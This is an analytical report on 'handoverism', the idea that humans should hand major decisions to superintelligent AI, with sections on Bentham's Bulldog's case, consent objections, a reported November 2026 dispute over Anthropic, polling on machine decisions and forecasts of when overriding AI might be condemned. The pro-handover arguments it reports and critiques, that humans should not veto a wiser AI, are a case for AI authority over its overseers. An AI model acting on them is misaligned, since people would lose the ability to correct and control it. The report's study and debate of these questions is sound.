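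The argument for reflective AI, which revises its values after careful moral reasoning, depends on how much is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog compares three possible futures: one shaped by the correct moral values, one shaped by a compromise between reasonable values, and one not guided by any particular values. They expect human control to lead to the unguided future. They guess that it would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, which would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. On those guesses, keeping humans in control would forfeit more than 99% of the future's potential value.

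Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping humans in charge with the AI as an adviser, because telling people the right thing to do often wouldn't be enough to make them do it. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, for example, rarely stop eating it. On this view, people would accept the advice that suited them and ignore the most radical recommendations, which are the ones they most need. Bentham's Bulldog compares letting humans veto a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the moves of chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Himmelreich made a similar argument about officials who override decision-support software, but he only claimed that they misjudge which cases are hard, while Bentham's Bulldog adds that people often don't much want to do what is right.

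Bentham's Bulldog argues that human control could harm third parties on an enormous scale, because nearly everyone who ever lives might be a digital mind, and humans might neglect or torment digital minds much as they have mistreated other groups. This argument doesn't require contempt for people who oppose a handover, and Bentham's Bulldog doesn't express any. But someone who accepted it would have the same kind of reason to condemn human control as campaigners had to condemn smoking near other people.

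### Six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over most critical decisions until AI met six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives. It could come from their good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or from studying their internal workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: the AIs want to find moral truths, sometimes hold views that people don't, and change their minds when they meet new evidence.
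- No lock-in: they are willing to revise their values and don't try to make their current ones permanent.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are capable enough for whatever they decide, and take over most decisions only once they are immensely superior to humans.
- Testing: they have already made good lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company. Humans also spend a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

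Current AI fails at least one of these. Bentham's Bulldog thinks Claude, Anthropic's AI, is too inconsistent to be president, but suspects that it would otherwise make better decisions than most presidents. So a person could accept the whole argument and still refuse a handover today.

Philosophical aptitude seems the hardest condition to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers disagree about most moral questions. If an AI reached a conclusion that nearly all of them rejected, they might be unable to tell whether it was right. Yet there would be little reason to hand decisions to an AI that only reached conclusions they already accepted.

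A company or government could also build an AI to serve its own interests and present it as wise. To prevent this, Bentham's Bulldog proposes an international AI project, or a rule that the leading AIs from several companies must all agree on a plan. Requiring agreement would help if the AIs had different faults, but much less if the companies trained them on similar data with similar methods, because they could then all make the same mistake.

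### Would a handover disenfranchise people?

Under a handover, most humans would lose their say in the biggest decisions. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human control could disenfranchise far more beings, if most future minds are digital and humans deny them rights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, though Bentham's Bulldog advises against taking the figure literally. If the figure were right, a handover with a one-in-a-million chance of improving each digital mind's life would benefit, on average, a billion digital minds for every human who lost a vote.

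That calculation is flawed because, with numbers so large, even a tiny chance that digital minds have experiences could justify taking away almost any human right. It also assumes that AIs would weigh everyone's interests fairly, although they would be deciding how to share resources between humans and other AIs. People don't usually let one party to a dispute judge it, however intelligent that party is.

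Another reply is a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they might lose almost nothing they value. This would answer much of the objection if humans could rely on the AIs to keep the agreement.

Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that people have an intrinsic right to a say in decisions. Voters already leave most decisions to representatives, few people object that children can't vote, and nobody thinks developing a cancer treatment requires input from people who know nothing about cancer. On this view, democracy is valuable only to the extent that it produces good decisions.

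These comparisons are weaker than they look. Voters can remove their representatives at the next election, and children get the vote when they grow up, but adults could not regain control after a permanent handover. Cancer researchers don't need a public vote on their work because nearly everyone agrees that they should try to cure cancer.

### Consent and the right to rule

Philosophers have argued about rule by the wise since Plato, who wanted philosophers to govern. A modern version is epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right not to have incompetent people make high-stakes political decisions for them, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. If AI became much better at governing, someone could use Brennan's principle to argue that human rulers violate everyone else's rights. But the principle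 only sets a minimum standard of competence, and a human government that meets this standard would still meet it if a more competent AI existed.

David Estlund gives the best-known reply to epistocracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Expertise does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Estlund thinks that political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and that reasonable people could always dispute who the moral experts are. He still cares about results, and defends democracy partly because he thinks it tends to decide better than chance. His objection would be especially strong against rule by an AI, since no one could fully examine the system whose judgment was in dispute.

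Teslo objects on grounds of consent that a handover would make humanity the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction it no longer decides. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also doubts that anyone could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, and sees no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. In its strongest form, the objection applies even if the AI governs well. A country made rich by a foreign ruler could still want independence, and people could want to direct their own future even if it went somewhat less well as a result.

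Supporters could answer that humanity might vote for a handover. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people might come to see how often humans make moral mistakes and let AI make the most important decisions, or that groups with rival moral views might agree to a handover because each expects the AI to side with them. A fair worldwide vote would answer part of Teslo's objection, but the voters would also be giving up control on behalf of people not yet born. John Stuart Mill thought that people could not validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts the concern, and would ideally make an early handover reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention.

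### Expecting a handover without wanting one

Many people who expect a handover do not seem to welcome it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation "the silent consensus". He told Axios that it was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, adding, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." Teslo describes talking to someone building AI at one of the largest companies, who expected humans to lose power permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence now and was more afraid that everyone would die.

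It is unclear how widespread either attitude is. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. This is her impression after three weeks of living in San Francisco, not a survey. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that the AI safety researcher Jan Leike has denied and disavowed Ball's "silent consensus".

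In Bicchieri's terms, the people Teslo describes have an empirical expectation of a handover, but a norm would also require a normative expectation. Someone who thinks resistance is futile has no particular reason to think it wrong, and may admire it. Teslo also told The New York Times that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. That resembles the group in Macy and Evtushenko's work in which everyone would act if one other person did, but nobody will go first. If she's right, a handover could happen even though many of those responsible would have preferred to prevent it.

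Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He considers handover a bad solution, but thinks the proposed alternatives, other than not building superintelligent AI, are worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, have no better plan, and are hoping to think of one later. The computer scientist Boaz Barak believes humans should stay in control. He would use AI to monitor other AIs, and keep aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. But he expects this to fail on the current path. His approach would need a limit on the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

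This argument for handover rests on necessity, so it would apply even to an AI that governed no better than people, if people couldn't control it or keep up with its rivals. Anyone persuaded by it should blame those who build superintelligence before blaming those who resist handing over power.

### The dispute of November 2026

The argument became public news on 25 November 2026 in *Scoop*, an Axios report by Mills (2026). Citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, Mills reported that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "and others" argued that when AI is provably better than people at curing disease or averting disasters, it is irrational "or even unethical" to keep control from it. Supporters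 used self-driving cars as their example, saying that once statistics show the cars are safer, it is logical for humans to drive far less, if at all.

This comes closer than anything else in the dispute to applying the moral forecast to government. However, Mills was paraphrasing, and the report quotes nobody who says that refusing would be unethical. Even the driving example, as she reports it, is about what is logical and includes no claim that people who keep driving do anything wrong.

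Rival executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a New York Times conference that month, according to Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

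Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender free will to AI. According to Castro, Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He wanted AI to stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios said it stood by its report. The report had included a statement from Anthropic that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

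Amodei's main complaint was that the Axios report confused governing society with completing a task. His examples of tasks, listed in Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thought more autonomy for AI in such tasks was "clearly desirable in many cases" and would save many lives. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

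Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best and points out that AI already makes some decisions whenever it writes code for someone. He also finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, infers from Amodei's writing and from more explicit remarks by other Anthropic leaders that Amodei does support handover.

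Amodei's earlier remarks, as collected by Axios, mostly fit the distinction. In February he said that where lives and safety are at stake, people will "really want to turn it over" to AI, which could easily refer to tasks such as driving. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, which is nearly the opposite of the view that refusing to hand decisions to AI is unethical. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, and deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. However, Amodei presented this as one possibility and said that the distribution could derive from human values.

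He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praise human control while building the same kinds of products. That criticism seems fair, since OpenAI and Meta are also automating more and more work. But the rivals' positioning also shows that in late 2026, executives risked their reputations by seeming to support a handover, not by rejecting one. According to Mills, some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed a political backlash. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, had just invoked the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public.

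### From driving to governing

Safety statistics for self-driving cars are persuasive because nearly everyone agrees that a car should reach its destination without hitting anyone, and researchers can count injuries per million miles. The comparison with governing works only if governing resembles driving in these ways.

Political decisions also settle what a society should aim for. Suppose an AI calculates that lowering a city's speed limit would save ten lives a year and add 5 million hours a year to residents' travel time. That is 500,000 hours, or about 57 years, for each life saved, spread over everyone who travels, a few minutes at a time. Even if the forecast is perfect, it doesn't determine whether the safety is worth the lost time, or whether drivers should lose time to make people who walk safer.

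Bentham's Bulldog would answer that a wise enough AI could get the goals right too. If there are objective moral truths, the AI should find and follow them. If there aren't, it could act like a parliament of the views people would hold after ideal reflection. For example, 50% of the seats might go to totalists, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, 30% to people with person-affecting views, who give little or no weight to creating extra happy people, and 20% to critical-level theorists, who think an extra life improves the world only if that life is good enough.

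But these views can conflict badly. As Bentham's Bulldog notes, the best world for a totalist could contain vast numbers of barely happy people, and a critical-level theorist might consider it worse than nothing. The parliament's decisions would therefore depend heavily on how the AI divided the seats. Nobody can observe what humanity would believe after ideal reflection, so people who disliked the result could always say the AI had divided the seats wrongly. An AI could have better moral judgment than any human without there being any evidence of it comparable to a crash record.

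Even where people agree on the goal, governments make too few of their most important decisions to produce good statistics. By the formula used earlier for robotaxi deaths, showing with 95% confidence that an AI government causes a catastrophe less than once a century would take about 300 years without a catastrophe (3.0 ÷ 0.01). A hundred countries could accumulate those years in three years, but if they all ran the same system, their records would not be independent, because a single flaw could affect every country at once. Control of nuclear weapons has the same problem. The goal of avoiding nuclear war is about as widely shared as road safety, but no one could wait long enough to compare human and AI records.

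Passengers can also decline to take a robotaxi, but citizens who reject an AI government would still have to obey it. Consent therefore matters much more to Teslo's argument than to most arguments about cars.

Governments could still use AI without a handover in Amodei's sense. Democracies already delegate decisions to experts when they can state the goal and check the results. The British government, for example, sets an inflation target and lets the Bank of England choose the interest rate. AI could take on similar work, such as forecasting floods or detecting tax fraud.

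The line between performing a task and governing is blurred, however, because many tasks involve small political choices. An AI that assesses claims for disability benefits has to trade off refusing people who qualify against paying people who don't. Suppose one setting wrongly refuses 100 people and wrongly pays 1,000, while another wrongly refuses 300 and wrongly pays 400. Choosing the first means accepting 600 more wrong payments to avoid 200 wrongful refusals, a ratio of three to one. Ministers could set that ratio themselves. If they left it to the software because its overall error rate was lower, they would be handing over a decision about fairness as well as the processing of claims.

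People could also come to blame officials for ignoring AI on the factual parts of a decision. If an AI forecast a flood, a minister dismissed the warning and people drowned, voters would probably blame the minister, as Bernstein's mock jurors blamed the radiologist who missed a bleed that an AI had flagged. But voters could still expect the minister, not the AI, to decide how much flood protection the country should pay for.

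## Whether and where the norm is likely to turn

Any forecast of whether the norm will turn has to specify a field and the conduct in it that people would condemn. The five historical cases suggest which conditions to look for, and recent experiments and polls show how far opinion would have to move.

### What separated the norms that turned

Each column below covers a practice that people could have condemned on the safety evidence.

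| | Smoking near others | Driving drunk | Refusing vaccines | Burning coal instead of using nuclear power | Operating lifts by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party harm | Small for each bystander | Large | Grows with the number who refuse | Large | Occasional accidents |
| Measurable line | Indoors or outdoors | Blood alcohol limit | Vaccinated or not | Death rates, but no agreed limit | Operator or no operator |
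| Identifiable victims | Few | Many | Few | Almost none | Few |
| Organised campaigners | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with governments | Mainly against nuclear power | None |
| Cheap alternative | Stepping outside | A designated driver | A cheap or free injection | None for most households | None for the operator |
| Organised opposition | Tobacco companies | Little | Anti-vaccination movements | The anti-nuclear movement | The operators' union |
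| Years taken | 26, from Hirayama's study to the last UK indoor ban | About 50, from the first US alcohol limit to the late 1980s | Under 2 during COVID-19, after more than 160 of dispute | Has not turned | About 20 for most of the jobs to go |
| Outcome | Strong norm | Strong norm | Strong norm, and a rival norm against compulsion | Stigma fell on nuclear power | Practice ended without stigma |

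Harm to third parties can't explain the different outcomes, because all five practices caused it. Named victims helped the campaign against drunk driving, but people came to condemn smokers and vaccine refusers even though campaigners could point to few such victims. Organised opposition slowed the campaign against smoking but didn't stop it.

Two conditions fit the outcomes better. Wherever a norm turned, campaigners or governments attacked the practice itself, and the people they blamed could easily comply. Most households couldn't choose which power station supplied them, and a lift operator couldn't automate the lift. For a norm to turn, people may need someone to blame who could easily have acted differently.

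Five cases are far too few to establish this. Suppose each of the six conditions in the table had a 50% chance of being present in each case, whatever the outcome. A given condition would match all five outcomes by luck with probability 1/2⁵, or 1 in 32. The probability that at least one of the six would do so is 1 − (31/32)⁶, or about 17%, and with 20 candidate conditions it would be 47%. Anyone filling in such a table also already knows the outcomes, which makes it easy to find a pattern. For example, if we blamed the landlord rather than the operator for a hand-operated lift, a cheap alternative would have existed from about 1950, and one of the two matches would disappear.

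### The aversion to machine decisions

Current opinion is far from the forecast. Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, reported nine studies of life-and-death decisions and parole. Participants in the United States and Canada read about a decision made by a person or a machine and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to be in charge.

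| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.53 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Drone strike that killed four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.28 |
| Risky surgery, patient died | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.90 |
| Risky surgery, patient recovered | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.72 |

Medicine had the smallest gaps, though the scenarios differed in too many ways to rank the fields precisely. People preferred the human even when the machine's decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray attribute this partly to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel.

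They also asked 100 people who should decide whether a child has the risky operation. Sixty-four chose a doctor advised by the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 4 chose the machine alone. So 68 wanted the machine involved, but 96 wanted the doctor to make the decision. These views are a fairly good starting point for a norm against ignoring AI, but a very poor one for a norm against overriding it.

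People favored a better-performing machine over a doctor only when they could compare the two directly. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose the machine. Other participants, who rated just one decision-maker, gave a machine with a 95% success rate 2.63 for acceptability and a doctor with a 75% rate 2.94, a difference that could be due to chance. Publishing the results of doctors and AI side by side might therefore change opinion more than publishing the AI's results alone.

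Machines may also need a much better record than people to get the same moral credit. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes experiments in which thousands of Americans judged the same acts by humans and by machines. César Hidalgo, who led the research, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If he is right, people will show some forgiveness to a doctor who overrules an AI in good faith and harms a patient, but not to an AI that makes the same mistake.

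### Regret, rules and persuasion

A norm against deciding without AI should make people feel worse about having asked a human. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, tested something close to this with 245 people in the UK. Participants imagined being a new employee at a consulting firm who could either use an AI tool or ask a senior analyst for help. They learned which of the two their colleagues or manager usually chose, which one they themselves had chosen, and that the client was disappointed with the result. Their average regret, from 1 to 5, was:

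| | Others usually ask an analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participant used AI | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Participant asked an analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

Using AI when the custom of the office was to ask an analyst raised regret by about 0.4 points, while asking an analyst when the custom was to use AI raised it by only 0.06. Even where everyone else used AI, participants regretted using it more than they regretted asking an analyst. One reason may be that people can blame an analyst, as participants who had asked one when AI was the custom often did.

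The study measured regret over a poor report, which is very different from blame for an injury. Participants also learned only what others did, so the study tested a descriptive norm, not an injunctive one. Earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, which Kornowicz and colleagues built on, included medical decisions and found a much stronger effect of custom. In those experiments, people who used an algorithm where that was normal regretted it less than people who relied on a human. Custom may therefore matter more in hospitals than in consulting firms.

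People seem more willing to accept AI when someone else has already set the rules. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies on companies that appointed either an AI or a person to enforce ethical standards, such as a ban on forced labour. Customers rated a bank 5.24 out of 7 when an AI enforced its standards and 4.21 when a human executive did. They also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36).

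Nyilasy and colleagues think these suspicions explain the preference for AI, but their fourth study only partly supports this. They told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put money before ethics. If suspicion were the whole explanation, this should have narrowed the gap in how willing people were to buy from the company, but the gap stayed almost the same, at 0.30 points compared with 0.32. The test was imperfect, though, because participants still suspected the executive more.

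In the final study, 302 Americans used a scale from 0 to 100 to say whether a human or an AI would act more ethically, with higher scores favouring the AI. The average was 46.9 for enforcing existing rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. Both averages are below 50, so even for enforcement people leaned slightly towards the human when they compared the two directly. The 12-point difference still suggests that a norm against human decisions would develop first where the rules are clear and people suspect the humans of bending them.

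An AI might also help spread such a norm by arguing for it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, the 165-person experiment, a supposed AI (actually recordings played by a researcher) that gave reasons for its answers to moral dilemmas influenced participants about as much as a human majority did. Without reasons, it had much less influence. In the group facing a human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from those participants wrote on their own forms, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. One participant who was unmoved by the AI explained, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me".

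The crowd therefore led people to misstate their private views, which Kuran calls preference falsification, while the AI's reasons may have changed those views. This is weak evidence about public opinion, because each group had only about 40 people and the study did not test whether the change lasted. But if people also see AI as having few ulterior motives, they might believe an AI that tells them overriding it is reckless, even though its developer would profit from that belief.

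### Moral opposition to AI itself

Some people already have strong moral views about AI, mostly against using it. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reprints a summary of research by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues. In 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, they found slightly more moralizing about AI than about vaccines or genetically modified food. In surveys, most opponents of AI said they wouldn't change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less, in some cases as long as 573 days after the researchers measured their moral views.

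If opponents mean it when they say that no benefit would change their minds, better accident statistics won't persuade them. But there are probably too few of them to block a norm by themselves. An earlier version of the paper, also called *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most participants did not oppose using AI, and Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) describes people who moralize AI as a loud minority. The surveys also asked about art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, few of which save lives, so opponents gave up little by rejecting any benefit.

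The same research found that a single general attitude best explained people's views of all four uses. A scandal about chatbots might therefore make people trust AI less in driving and in medicine, where it is used to read scans. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) similarly argues that vagueness about what "AI" means is fuelling a moral panic. It largely blames AI companies, arguing that public fear of AI as a single powerful thing diverts attention from the harm their products actually do.

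People distinguish between uses of AI to some extent. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 applications. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the applications were. A good safety record mostly improves perceived risk and benefit, so an AI judge could make very few mistakes and still seem unnatural or leave nobody to hold to account.

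### Where stigma falls now

Polls show that the safety record of driverless cars has changed opinion little so far. In February 2026, 71% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in one and 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). In YouGov's May survey, *Driverless Cars* (2026), 61% picked a car driven by an average person and 11% picked a driverless one. In another YouGov poll, 78% said they would take a taxi with a human driver if the price and convenience were the same.

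Familiarity might make people more accepting of driverless cars. In June, 36% of people in Austin considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). Waymo already has a crash record in Austin, but the cities differ in other ways, and a campaign group ran the poll. Gallup found in October 2025 that 31% of Americans expected driverless cars to be common within five years, up 12 points since 2018, but the share willing to own or lease one had stayed at 19%.

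At the end of 2026, stigma falls mainly on using AI. It is strongest where AI replaces a person in art or companionship, decides to kill, or would govern. People who ignore AI are blamed in much narrower circumstances, chiefly when a doctor dismisses a correct warning, as the mock-jury studies show, or when a driver wrongly takes over from a car that was driving safely. There are a few hints of broader blame. For example, the podcast page *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* links to a post from the psychologist Paul Bloom's newsletter titled "Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?" The question would have made little sense five years ago, but asking it is still far from condemning academics who refuse.

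### A forecast by field

The percentages below are this report's own rough estimates, not results from a survey or model. Each is the probability that by the end of 2045 more than half of American adults would call the conduct morally wrong even if nobody was hurt. This standard, which many people already apply to drunk drivers, excludes simple anger at a bad result. "Overriding" means overruling the AI after considering its advice.

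| Field | Deciding without AI | Overriding AI | Requiring human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Driving | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Military force | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Criminal sentencing | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Hiring | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Elected government | 15% | 5% | 2% |

Twenty years is about how long the faster changes in the historical table took, excluding the pandemic. AI is improving much faster than cigarettes or cars changed, but the polls suggest that moral opinion is changing more slowly than AI. Over ten years, the figure for reading scans without AI would be about 30%, and every other figure would be below 10%.

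#### Radiology

Radiology meets more of the conditions than any other field. The patient is a third party, the software is cheap compared with a missed diagnosis, and a record can show whether the doctor used it. A doctor can comply by running the program and still make the final decision. In Bigman and Gray's study, 64 of 100 participants wanted the surgery decision made this way. No group equivalent to Mothers Against Drunk Driving exists yet, though malpractice lawyers have a financial reason to apply some of the same pressure.

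The 60% combines three guesses:

1. There is a 95% chance that AI will clearly improve the reading of common scans.
2. If so, there is a 90% chance that nearly all radiologists will use it.
3. If both happen, there is a 70% chance that most people will think it wrong to do without it.

Multiplying the three guesses gives 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.6. The third is the least certain, because people could regard a doctor who works without AI as old-fashioned and simply go elsewhere.

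Overriding gets half that figure because turning against it also requires people to believe that the doctor's second look usually makes things worse. Harm from requiring a doctor's approval is harder to blame on anyone, and such a rule matches what most people say they want.

#### Driving

Human driving has the strongest evidence against it and plenty of identifiable victims, but it has no cheap alternative yet. If there is a 65% chance that most American households can cheaply use a self-driving car for ordinary journeys well before 2045, and a 30% chance that most people would then condemn driving yourself, the chance of both is about 20%. The 30% is low because most of the people who would have to condemn driving currently drive themselves, whereas non-smokers could condemn smoking without giving anything up.

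Supporters of self-driving cars are also trying to calm fears of a ban on human driving. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* says that governments can allow self-driving cars without requiring anyone to use them, and acknowledges that many people who like driving fear losing it. This is sensible politics, but it leaves no obvious campaigners against human driving.

People are more likely to condemn someone for overriding a self-driving car than for driving an ordinary one. The reverse is true in radiology, where deciding without AI is more likely to be condemned than overriding it. Someone who takes over from a self-driving car already has the safer alternative available, so anyone who condemned ordinary driving would probably condemn overriding too, and some people would condemn only overriding. But the norm would need an exception for emergencies. In a University of Texas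 at Austin survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong.

The third column covers laws that would require a human driver in every robotaxi. Some commentators already blame politicians for deaths such laws might cause, but most voters are more comfortable with a human at the wheel.

#### Military force

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated, and the system that acts without human intervention was the least popular use in every country. A norm against requiring human approval to kill would have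 to overcome this unpopularity almost everywhere.

But people were fairly open to military AI in general, and those who thought AI benefited society supported it most. This makes a norm against deciding without AI more plausible. If software could reliably spot civilians near a target, people might condemn a commander who attacked without using it.

They would probably object even more to a commander who attacked after the software had warned of civilians. A norm against that alone is perhaps 50% likely by 2045. The 10% in the table is for a norm against overruling AI in either direction, and it is lower because few people seem likely to also condemn an officer who held fire when the AI advised an attack.

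#### Criminal sentencing

In sentencing, only mistaken leniency produces identifiable victims. If a judge releases someone whom an AI rated as dangerous and that person kills, the victim's family can blame the judge. If the judge imprisons someone whom the AI rated as safe, nobody can observe that the prisoner would have committed no crimes if released. A norm could therefore develop (perhaps 25% likely) against overriding the AI to be lenient but not against overriding it to be severe. This would push judges towards harsher sentences, even if the AI's advice was balanced.

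A general norm against human control of criminal sentencing is much less likely, because a sentence also expresses how much punishment a crime deserves, and that can't be determined from reoffending statistics. Parole produced the largest gap in Bigman and Gray's studies. People are more likely to accept AI for checking whether sentences follow existing guidelines, which is closer to the compliance work that Nyilasy and colleagues studied.

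#### Hiring

Employers who choose badly harm the applicants they wrongly reject, but those applicants rarely find out. A company that interviews 100 people and hires 10 never learns how the other 90 would have performed, so it can't easily show that an AI would have chosen better. There is also no agreed measure of a good employee.

Suspicion of human motives is the best reason to expect the norm to turn in hiring. People who think managers favour their friends, or discriminate by race or sex, might come to see an interview without AI as an excuse for bias. But critics have accused hiring software of discrimination too, and a rejected applicant who wants an explanation may find one from software harder to accept than one from a manager.

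#### Elected government

People could come to think a minister reckless for making a major decision without consulting AI, much as they might now blame one who refused to see any experts. This norm would leave the minister in charge. People are less likely to condemn ministers for overruling AI, because voters disagree about the goals and can't check most of the results.

Requiring human approval means refusing to hand over power to AI. The estimated chance that this comes to be seen as wrong is low, at 2%, even though some forecasters expect AI far more capable than any human well before 2045. A handover could still happen for other reasons, such as competition between countries, and the norm might then develop among people who grew up with AI in power. That would take longer than 20 years.

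### Signs that should change the estimates

How much new evidence should change an estimate depends on how much more likely that evidence is if the norm is coming than if it isn't. The 20% estimate for driving is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose that by 2035 families of people killed by human drivers have formed a national group that blames human driving itself. If such a group is four times as likely to appear when the norm is coming as when it isn't, the odds would become 4 to 4, raising the estimate to 50%. No other single sign would justify so large a change, because campaigners who oppose the practice itself are one of the two conditions that match the historical outcomes.

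Insurance pricing would be weaker evidence, and discounts for automated driving are little evidence of a change in morals. But if careful human drivers' premiums rose because juries had begun to punish people for choosing to drive, it would be reasonable to estimate a 30% chance that the norm will turn in driving.

If an American appeals court held a radiologist negligent for not consulting an AI, the first radiology figure should rise only to about 70%, since the law can require things that nobody feels strongly about. A professional code would be better evidence of a moral norm, because doctors would be judging one another. If the American Medical Association told its members that working without a proven AI was unethical, the figure could reasonably rise to 80%. A code that protected doctors who overrode the AI after a documented second look should lower the figure for overriding, perhaps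 from 30% to 20%.

A major disaster caused by AI would do most to lower the estimates. If one killed thousands, the figures for overriding and for requiring approval should fall by at least half in every field, including those where AI had not failed. Fifteen years passed between the Fukushima accident and the restart of a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, so a comparable AI disaster in the early 2030s could affect opinion for most of the period. It should have less effect on the estimate for reading scans without AI, because a frightened public could still want doctors to use AI as long as they made the decisions themselves.

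Political division would also lower the estimates. If Republicans and Democrats came to disagree about self-driving cars as sharply as they do about vaccine mandates, it would be hard for a norm to gain the support of more than half of all adults.

The most direct test would be a survey that adapts the vaccination study's question about a relative's marriage, asking how people would feel if a relative married someone who insists on driving themselves or a doctor who often overrules AI. Today the answers would probably show no stigma. If even 10% of respondents objected, and that share grew over several years, it would be better evidence of a changing moral norm than any court ruling or insurance premium.

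## What the norm would do to human oversight

A norm against overriding AI would matter most to the people whose job includes overriding it. An overseer who rejects a good decision is on record as having made that choice alone, while one who accepts a bad decision can say that the AI recommended it and that most colleagues would have done the same.

Suppose an overseer cares only about avoiding blame, and a wrong override brings nine times as much blame as a wrong acceptance. If *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, the expected blame is 9(1 − *p*) for overriding and *p* for accepting, so the overseer will override only when *p* is above 90%. But if the AI's mistake would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless override, it is best to override whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. A nurse thinking only about blame would therefore accept an AI's order that she saw as having a 20% chance of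 being a fatal dose, even though she should stop it.

### How overseers respond to blame

Bail judges seem to respond to this kind of incentive. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright explains this by arguing that mistakes had milder consequences for judges when part of the blame could fall on the recommendation.

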